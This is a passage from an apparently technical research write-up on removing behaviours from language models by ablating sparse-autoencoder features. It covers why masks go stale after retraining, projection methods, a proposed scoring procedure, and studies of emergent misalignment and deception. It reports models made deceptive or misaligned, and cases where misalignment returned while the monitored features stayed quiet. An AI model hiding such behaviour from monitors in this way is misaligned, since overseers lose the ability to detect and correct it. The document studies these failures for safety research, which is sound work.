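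Researchers can limit drift by penalising it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes fine-tuning CLIP, a model that links images with text, with a penalty for adding or removing SAE features. The fine-tuned model had a feature overlap of 0.78 with the original, and fine-tuning mostly changed the strength of the features that remained. In repeated ablation, however, such a penalty would interfere with recovery training, which should let the function return by any route.

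An index mask also misses whatever the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behaviour could be recovered, mainly through the SAE's reconstruction error.

### Zeroing a feature need not clear its direction

Researchers can store each ablated feature's decoder vector and project it out of later activations instead of keeping the SAE. This isn't equivalent to zeroing the feature, because a dictionary usually has far more features than the activation vector has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap.

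Suppose feature a has the decoder vector (1, 0) and feature b has (0.6, 0.8). Researchers set a to zero, while b has an activation of 5. Feature b then contributes

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

so the activation vector still has 3 along a's direction. A later layer that reads this direction receives a signal of 3 even though a is off.

The same happens when researchers ablate a set of features, because the usual method, as in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), subtracts only what those features contribute. Projecting out feature a's direction would remove everything along it, turning (3, 4) into (0, 4), but would also distort feature b, which may be unrelated to the behaviour.

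Retraining can make a stored direction out of date. Suppose the network used to represent a concept along (1, 0) and now represents it along (0.6, 0.8). At a strength of 5, the activation is (3, 4), and projecting out the stored direction leaves (0, 4). The concept keeps 80% of its strength. The masked score counts this remainder as function that the old features don't carry.

One possible remedy is to update the stored direction along with the network. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the residual streams of different language models and used them to transfer SAE weights, probes and steering vectors (vectors added to activations to change a model's behaviour). Each map multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant.

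Researchers could fit a similar map M from the network's activations before retraining to those after it, and replace a stored decoder vector v with Mv. They would need activations from before the ablation, because ablated activations have no component along v and so can't be used to learn where M should send it. Even then, M could predict activations well overall but be wrong about one rarely used direction.

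### Removing several directions

Projecting out overlapping directions one after another can restore one that was already clear. Start with the activation (1, 1). Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). This has a component of 0.8 along (0.6, 0.8), so projecting out that direction gives

(0, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36)

The activation now has a component of −0.48 along (1, 0), where it had none a step earlier. Projecting out (1, 0) again gives (0, 0.36). Each further pass through both directions shrinks the activation to 36% of its previous size, so it approaches zero but never reaches it.

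Subtracting both components of the original vector at once doesn't work either, because it removes the overlap twice. The result is (1, 1) − (1, 0) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.84, −0.12).

A joint projection avoids both errors. Researchers put the stored directions into the columns of a matrix D and multiply each activation vector by

P = I − D(DᵀD)⁺Dᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped. The entries of DᵀD are the overlaps between directions, including the 0.6 in the example. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even if some directions are combinations of others.

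P removes the span of the stored directions, meaning every linear combination of them. The two example directions span the plane, so P turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). If the vectors had a third entry that was zero in both directions, P would turn (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 1).

Researchers can get the same result one direction at a time if they first subtract each new direction's overlap with the earlier ones. Here (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which points along (0, 1). Projecting out (1, 0) and then (0, 1) leaves the zero vector.

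Joint projection does more collateral damage as the list of directions grows. Each MLP block in DistilGPT-2 outputs a 768-dimensional vector. If Kapelko had ablated 250 features in each of two layers, joint projection could remove up to 250 of the 768 dimensions in each layer, about a third, along with anything else the model represents there. A low masked score might then reflect general damage.

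### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method that resembles repeated ablation but leaves the network unchanged. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict a concept from a set of vectors, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains another classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. (A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors for which its output is zero.)

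On fixed data, each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. For example, after researchers remove (1, 0), every vector in the data has the form (0, y). Each training step of a linear classifier with a standard convex loss changes the weights by a multiple of an input vector, so weights that start at zero keep the form (0, w). The next classifier can find (0, 1) but not (0.6, 0.8), so removing its direction can't restore anything along (1, 0).

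Whether an old mask still marks the same function depends on how researchers train the classifier. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, point out that sequential projection can revisit earlier directions when the penalty on the classifier's weights treats directions unequally. Such a penalty can tilt the weights towards a direction already removed from the data. They avoid this by removing each new direction's overlap with the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues recalculate a joint projection in each round, which also works when the directions overlap.

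Retraining changes the network's activations, so the guarantee that no linear classifier works on the old activations is no evidence about the new ones. If the projection is off during retraining, the network can use the old direction again, and the next classifier may find a direction such as (0.6, 0.8). If the projection stays on, the network can still learn to encode the concept in other directions.

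When Ravfogel and colleagues applied their method to neural classifiers, they avoided this problem by freezing the whole network except the last layer, which they retrained on the projected vectors. They also say the method is limited by its need for training data from the same distribution as the data it is later applied to.

Even on fixed data, the method removes only what a linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe word vectors, using words with strong male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so failing to recover a concept with one classifier doesn't show that the concept is gone.

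A stored direction may also have included features other than the concept from the start. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a linear classifier can use features that correlate with a concept even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This can happen because common training methods favour a wide gap between the two classes, and a correlated feature can widen it.

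Suppose the first entry of a vector represents a person's profession and the second represents gender, but a classifier trained to predict gender uses the direction (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projecting out the classifier's direction changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The profession entries now have opposite signs, so a profession classifier that ignored gender before the projection would now treat the two people differently. Kumar and colleagues also prove that enough rounds of projection can destroy all the information in a representation.

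### What the number of rounds measures

Researchers sometimes measure how widely a network spreads a concept by counting the directions they have to remove. Jin and colleagues show that this count can change when the network represents the same concept in different coordinates.

In their simplest example, S is a random number whose sign is the concept, and N is independent noise. If a network stores (S, N), the classifier uses the direction (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves only noise. If the network instead stores (S + N, N), it holds the same information, but the classifier uses the direction (1, −1), because the first entry minus the second is S. Projecting that out leaves a value proportional to S + 2N, which still correlates with S, so the method needs a second round.

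Projecting out (1, 0) alone would also have been enough in the second case, because it turns (S + N, N) into (0, N), which has no information about S. The method took two rounds because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for removing it.

Jin and colleagues prove that, for a concept with two parts, similar mixing raises the number of removed dimensions from two to four. In an eight-dimensional test, the method removed two directions in the original coordinates but all eight after the researchers stretched the coordinates unequally, even though removing two would still have been enough.

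They found the same sensitivity in V-JEPA2, a video model, using images of a hand either touching or not touching an object. Before any removal, a classifier ranked a touching image above a non-touching one 82.2% of the time. After ten removals, a newly trained classifier did so 66.5% of the time in the original coordinates, but 77.6% of the time on average after the researchers had stretched the coordinates without losing information. The test used five particular stretches, so it shows that the effect occurs in real features but not how large it usually is.

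Retraining can mix coordinates in a similar way. A function may then take more rounds to remove than before, even if it is no more widely spread across the network. Kapelko's deception score persisted over ten cycles, but this is therefore weak evidence that many separate features carry deception.

### Matching features in a new dictionary

When an old dictionary no longer fits, researchers can train a new SAE on the current network and look for the old features in it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, tested this kind of matching on three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They matched two features if each was the other's closest counterpart and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

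When SAEs were trained on the same network and differed only in their random starting values, only 1.1–3.9% of their features matched. A researcher who refitted an SAE from new starting values would therefore lose nearly all of an old mask, whether or not the function had moved.

Matching worked much better when Borobia and colleagues used the same starting values for the SAEs they trained before and after pruning. In Gemma 3 1B, 52–84% of features had a match after they pruned 20–30% of the weights. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate after 30% pruning was 79.4% with one method and 21.3% with another. They didn't retrain any of the pruned models, and retraining could lower these rates.

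The shared starting values may also inflate the match rates. A feature that rarely fires gets few training updates, so its vector could stay near its starting point in both SAEs and count as a match whatever it represents. After Borobia and colleagues pruned the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. The shared starting values could help explain this gap, but the researchers suggest instead that rare features rely on specialised weights, which pruning is less likely to disrupt.

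They also compared well-matched and poorly matched features by ablating them one at a time. The effect on the model's output differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups, and the researchers conclude that geometric survival doesn't predict a feature's importance. But they describe replacing the activation vector with the SAE's output, apparently without adding back the reconstruction error. Much of the measured change may have come from that replacement, which is the same whichever feature they ablate.

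Researchers also can't rely on how well an old SAE reconstructs new activations to decide whether they need a new one. Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained, and only 2.4% after Borobia and colleagues pruned half the weights with a method called Wanda. The same pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64.2 to 34,020, leaving it unable to predict text.

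### Masks on weight positions

A weight keeps its position when its value changes, so a mask on weights needs no SAE or matching. Kum and colleagues tested whether a mask on their coding region, the weights that matter for code but not for general text, still affects the same ability after a model changes. They measured each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient on a set of texts.

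They found such regions in two Llama models and a Mistral model of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then reused them in seven altered versions of each model. Three versions used quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, and three used pruning to remove 30% of the weights. The seventh used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them.

In all 21 comparisons, zeroing the original region in the altered model reduced its success on programming problems to zero or near zero. Zeroing matched weights outside the region left the model with a score 60.9–115.0% of its previous one.

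The positions remained effective even though a new search chose many different weights. When Kum and colleagues repeated the search on each altered model, it recovered 22.4–73.0% of the original region, with a median of about 60%. On an unchanged model with different text samples, the search recovered at least 92.7% on average. Low overlap between an old mask and a new search therefore doesn't show that the old mask has stopped working.

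They then zeroed three groups of weights separately: those in both the old and the new region (shared), those only in the old one (lost), and those only in the new one (new). These are four of the 21 cases, with the percentage of programming problems solved:

| Altered model | Nothing zeroed | Shared weights zeroed | Lost weights zeroed | New weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, quantised with GPTQ | 48.8 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 33.5 |
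| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 56.1 | 7.3 | 50.0 | 56.1 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 34.1 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, smallest weights pruned | 53.0 | 22.6 | 13.4 | 6.1 |

Zeroing the shared weights did the most damage in 20 of the 21 cases. Group size doesn't explain this, because the shared group was the smallest of the three in seven cases, and zeroing it still did the most damage in six of them. But zeroing it reduced the score to zero in only four cases, so the other weights usually contributed too.

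The last row is the exception, and it also had the lowest overlap, 22.4%. Zeroing its new weights did more damage than zeroing either of the other groups, but zeroing the whole original region still left almost no coding ability. The model seems to need both the old and the new weights, like an AND gate. Researchers who tested only the old mask would miss the importance of the new weights.

The regions also affect more than coding. In the original Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing a coding region containing 0.5% of the weights lowered accuracy on maths problems from 81.5% to 18.0%, while zeroing the matched weights lowered it only to 74.5%. A masked score for one ability can therefore fall because the mask damages a different ability that the first depends on.

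Kum and colleagues did not retrain a model after removing a region from it. Quantisation and pruning involved no further training. For the LoRA comparison, they took the region from a fully fine-tuned model and tested it in a LoRA model trained separately from the same starting point. Both models learned from 500 general instruction examples, which created no particular pressure to move coding ability elsewhere. Recovery training after an ablation does create that pressure, because the model can reduce its error by rebuilding the lost function elsewhere.

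Researchers can still use a position mask to detect a return to removed components if the ablation zeroed a unit's outgoing weights and retraining restored them. Zeroing those weights again removes the unit's whole contribution, even if the unit now responds to something else. An SAE feature usually has no such set of weights in the original network, because many weights help produce its direction and many later weights read it. For SAE features, researchers must therefore rely on indices, directions or matching, all of which retraining can make unreliable.

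## A scoring procedure that tells the explanations apart

Researchers can separate most explanations for a recovered behaviour by combining the live and masked scores with two more tests, random controls and a few extra training runs. The following procedure is a proposal based on the evidence about self-repair, retraining and outdated masks, and nobody seems to have tried it in full.

### Steps for each round

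A round starts with a network that has just finished recovery training. A is the set of features removed earlier, and B is the set that researchers plan to ablate next.

1. Save the network and everything that defines A: the SAE, the feature numbers, the decoder vectors, the text on which each feature fired most strongly, and the positions of any weights set to zero. Keep some activations from before each ablation as well, because fitting a map from old directions to new ones requires them.
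2. Rebuild the mask for A in the retrained network. If the ablation zeroed a unit's outgoing weights, use their positions. Otherwise, refit the SAE from the same starting values, match its features to the old ones, and compare the result with a mask made from the stored directions.
3. Choose B using one set of prompts, and keep a different set for scoring.
4. Test the behaviour four times on the scoring prompts, with A's mask off or on and B's ablation off or on. Don't train the network between tests.
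5. Repeat the tests with random features in place of A, and then in place of B.
6. Record general performance in all four tests.
7. Ablate B, add it to A, and run recovery training in several versions, including one with no ablation.

Step 3 uses separate prompts because some features may look important only on the prompts used to find them. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose SAE features with 44 prompts and scored their method on 29 others. At its strongest settings, the method looked better on the original 44 than on the 29.

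Step 4 tests the network's behavior because feature activity can be misleading. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true, and used a probe to read truth from the model's activations. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as ablating features that also mattered to the model's answer. But ablating 16 of the probe-only features changed the answer on only 6% of statements, compared with 13% for 16 of the shared features.

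A test of deception should include both true and false statements, because counting changed answers alone can make a general preference for one answer look like honesty. When the researchers ablated the shared features on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the model became no more accurate.

Step 6 is necessary because a network that can no longer produce a usable answer can't deceive. The same researchers interpreted an ablation only if the model still answered "True" or "False". For open-ended answers, a study could record what share are coherent, along with perplexity and accuracy on an unrelated task.

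### What the four tests measure

Each score has two digits. The first digit is 1 if the mask on the earlier removals is on, and the second is 1 if the new ablation is on.

| | New components running | New components ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier masks off | y00 | y01 |
| Earlier masks on | y10 | y11 |

Here y00 is the live score and y10 is the masked score. All four scores come from the same weights, so the differences between them can't come from training.

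Just after their own ablation, the old components contribute nothing. If they contribute something after recovery training, that much has returned. Researchers can measure it in two ways:

effect of the old components with the new ones present = y00 − y10

effect of the old components with the new ones absent = y01 − y11

The matching figure for the new components is

effect of the new components with the old ones masked = y10 − y11

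The interaction is how much more the old components matter when the new ones are absent:

interaction = (y01 − y11) − (y00 − y10) = y10 + y01 − y00 − y11

This is the same interaction as in conditional co-ablation, written in terms of the four scores. These are the results for the earlier additive and saturating examples, if B contains all the remaining features:

| | Additive | Saturating |
|---|---|---|
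| y00 | 10 | 10 |
| y10 | 3 | 8 |
| y01 | 7 | 10 |
| y11 | 0 | 0 |
| Old components, new ones present | 7 | 2 |
| Old components, new ones absent | 7 | 10 |
| New components, old ones masked | 3 | 8 |
| Interaction | 0 | 8 |

In the saturating case, y00 − y10 is just 2, and only the second measurement, y01 − y11, shows that the old components can produce the whole behaviour.

The backup heads in GPT-2-small show that this happens in real models. Ablating the primary heads alone lowered the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, but Gong and colleagues found that ablating them together with the backups did more damage than the sum of the separate effects. The interaction is therefore positive if the primaries are treated as the old components and the backups as the new ones.

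A positive interaction means the two sets can partly replace each other, and a negative one means they depend on each other. In the earlier AND example, the scores are 8, 0, 0 and 0, so the interaction is −8. Chen and colleagues saw the corresponding patterns when they removed connections from circuits. In AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. In OR gates, removing one did little damage. In ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

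Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same formula for interactions between components and argue that researchers should treat these interactions as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate them. For a single figure for the old components, the average of their two effects is reasonable. In the saturating case, averaging gives 6 for the old components and 4 for the new ones, which add up to the full 10. But the average doesn't show that either set could supply most of the behaviour alone.

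Statisticians call a plan of this kind a factorial design. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes one for five changes to a language model, which can be combined in 32 ways. The researchers ran only 16 of these combinations to save computing, which made some effects impossible to tell apart. Two switches have only four combinations, so there is little reason to skip any.

The interaction is noisier than a simple difference because it combines four scores. With 1,000 prompts and success rates near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, 3.2 points, so an interaction of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. Using the same prompts in all four tests usually reduces this error, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs. Measuring that variation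 requires repeating the training with different random seeds.

The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the four success rates are 80%, 40%, 40% and 20%. Each removal halves the rate, so the interaction is zero on a logarithmic scale but 40 + 40 − 80 − 20 = −20 in percentage points. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

### Matched random controls

A mask can lower a score just by disturbing the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a control that would suit repeated ablation well. They gave Gemma-2-2B tasks that it could solve only from information in the prompt. In one task, the prompt paired sets of trigger words with labels, and the model had to find a trigger set among other words and give its label.

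They found nine SAE features that were active in nearly all examples of this task. When they set all nine to zero at the last prompt position and kept the reconstruction error, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. They then ablated 20 random sets of nine features that fired about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. Accuracy with these sets averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

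Hoang and colleagues scored only examples that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and any disturbance could only lower it. The random sets show how large a drop to expect from disturbance alone. This comparison matters more when the effect is small. With a different type of SAE, ablating five chosen features lowered accuracy on a copying task to 95.7%, but ablating random sets lowered it to 98.3%. Roughly 40% of the drop would therefore have happened with randomly chosen features.

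Twenty random sets is a sensible minimum. If the chosen features were no different from the random ones, they would do more damage than all 20 sets only one time in 21, or just under 5%.

Matching the sets only by size can make the control too weak, because most SAE features are inactive on any given input and ablating random ones may do nothing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating random sets matched only by size hardly changed the model's next-token predictions. Researchers can check that a control does something by comparing the model's text with and without it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated a random direction and found that this changed 42 of 50 responses, yet the behaviour under study appeared in 19, compared with 21 without ablation.

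In repeated ablation, the random control set for A has to grow along with A. Otherwise, in late rounds, researchers would compare a mask on hundreds of features with a control that affects only a few dozen.

### Four training arms

The four tests show where a function is after recovery training, but not what the training did. That requires separate versions of the training, or arms, that start from the same network and use the same data, number of steps and learning rate. The figures in this table are invented and show how often the model produces the behaviour, which starts at 40%:

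| Arm | Ablated features during training | After ablation | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time removal | Free to regrow | 10% | 55% |
| Masks held during training | Held at zero | 10% | 25% |
| Matched random removal | Free to regrow | 38% | 59% |
| No removal | None | 40% | 60% |

Ablating the chosen features lowers the rate by 30 points, while ablating random ones lowers it by 2, so the chosen features matter. When the masks stay on during training, the model gains 15 points through other components. It gains 45 when the ablated features can regrow, so about 30 points of the recovery depend on that regrowth. Training also raises the rate by 20 points when nothing is ablated, so some of the gain in the other arms is probably new learning.

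Researchers should test the held-mask arm with the masks on and with them off. As with a projection held during training, the weights behind a mask can stay unchanged, so the behaviour can return when the mask is removed. A high y00 with a low y10 would mean that the function had survived in the masked weights rather than regrown.

The random arm should treat its features the same way as the arm it checks. A full comparison therefore needs two random arms, one with the features free and one with them held at zero. Each arm also needs its own sequence of rounds, because an untrained network is a poor comparison for one after ten rounds of recovery training. With four arms, ten rounds require 40 training runs per seed. This is practical for a model as small as DistilGPT-2 but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

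### Evidence on masks held during training

Most of the evidence comes from attempts to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects chosen directions out of a model's activations throughout fine-tuning but not during testing. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

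Drake and Eberstadt tried a version that removes a single direction derived from the misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and judged 800 answers to unrelated questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, 4.75% of the answers were misaligned. With the direction removed in every training pass, the figure was 1.6%, again with nothing removed at test time. Removing a matched random direction instead gave 4.4%. The pattern held in three training seeds, although the percentages represent only about 38, 13 and 35 misaligned answers.

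This experiment had a no-removal arm, a held-mask arm and a random arm, so it is good evidence that keeping the right direction off during training has a specific effect. But the experiment prevented a model from learning something new, whereas repeated ablation is meant to remove a behaviour the model already has, and the weights that produce that behaviour may remain intact while the mask is on.

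How researchers suppress a direction also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt trained models on harmful medical advice and subtracted a fixed amount along the misaligned direction at each step, the models became more misaligned once the subtraction stopped. The misalignment rate rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter version, while random directions caused no increase. They think training compensated by pushing further along the direction. Suppose training favours a value of 5 and researchers always subtract 3. The model can learn to produce 8, and still does when the subtraction stops. A mask that fixes the value at zero doesn't reward this compensation, because it also removes whatever the model adds along the direction.

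#### The 88% and 0% results

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, December 2025) appears to show a much larger effect. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a small language model on insecure code with warnings not to use it. Despite the warnings, the model learned to write insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, up from 16.7% before fine-tuning. Enkhbayar then identified four SAE features that were more active when a model produced insecure code. Holding these features at zero during generation left the rate at 88%, while holding them at zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%.

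Enkhbayar concludes that the behaviour is stored in the weights and that redundant circuits compensate when the features are off only during generation. The design is too weak to support this, because Enkhbayar reports no arm with the same fine-tuning but no ablation, and none with random features ablated. The training data for the ablated run also isn't clear, and it could explain the result, since fine-tuning on especially clean code in the same paper lowered the rate to 10.0% without any ablation.

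The 88% result also raises doubts about the features, because if turning them off changes nothing, they may have little to do with the behaviour. In that case, the training is more likely than the ablation to have caused the fall to 0%. Redundancy could explain both results, but confirming that would require the missing experimental arms.

Enkhbayar doesn't say whether the features were still at zero in the final test, so the 0% could be a live score or a masked one. The main behavioural results come from Llama-3.2-3B and the SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, so it isn't clear that the 88% is comparable with the 76.7%. The paper doesn't give sample sizes, but all six rates in its main table are multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition.

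### What each pattern of results suggests

In this table, 10 is the original level of the behaviour and 1 is close to none. Real results will be less tidy, and several explanations can be true at once.

| Explanation | y00, y10, y01, y11 | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The removal worked | 1, 1, 1, 1 | General performance is normal, and further training doesn't restore the behaviour easily |
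| General damage | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Perplexity and unrelated tasks are worse too, and random removal has a similar effect |
| Function returned to old components | 10, 1, 10, 1 | Recovery is much weaker with masks held during training |
| Function moved to the new components | 10, 10, 1, 1 | Recovery is about as strong with masks held |
| Old and new components can each do most of the work | 10, 8, 10, 0 | The interaction is large and positive |
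| Function moved to components outside A and B | 10, 10, 10, 10 | A rebuilt mask gives the same scores, and a new search finds other features |
| The dictionary is out of date | 10, 10, 10, 10 | A rebuilt mask lowers y10 |
| Training taught the behaviour again | Any | The score rises by a similar amount with no removal |

The four tests produce identical scores for two pairs of explanations. The first pair is successful removal and general damage, which can be separated only by the record of general performance. The second is an outdated dictionary and movement to unknown components, which can be separated only by a check on the mask.

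Ustaomeroglu and Qu faced the second of these problems. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice while penalising growth in 20 SAE features at layer 20. They had chosen these features because adjusting them could cause or reduce misalignment. After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were incoherent. Penalising 20 random features didn't help.

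The misalignment came back with longer training. At a weaker setting, it reached about 32% after two passes, while the penalty stayed close to zero. Anyone watching only the 20 features would have thought the method was still working.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then tested three explanations. One was that the SAE had become outdated. It still reconstructed the activations well, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because an SAE can also reconstruct the activations of a model that pruning has ruined. Another was that later layers had learned to work around the penalty. The misalignment still returned when those layers were frozen, so changes in them weren't necessary for its return.

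The remaining explanation was that the function had moved to other features at or before layer 20. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the original model's at every generated token, misalignment fell to zero, so the function must have passed through that layer. A new search found 20 features with about 60% of the original set's power to steer the behaviour. Penalising a larger set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower during long training.

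So the misalignment most likely moved to new features, but it may have returned to the old ones. The penalty measured the 20 features only on the training text, so they could have been active on the test prompts without anyone noticing. Setting them to zero during the final test would have given y10 and shown how much of the returned misalignment still depended on them.
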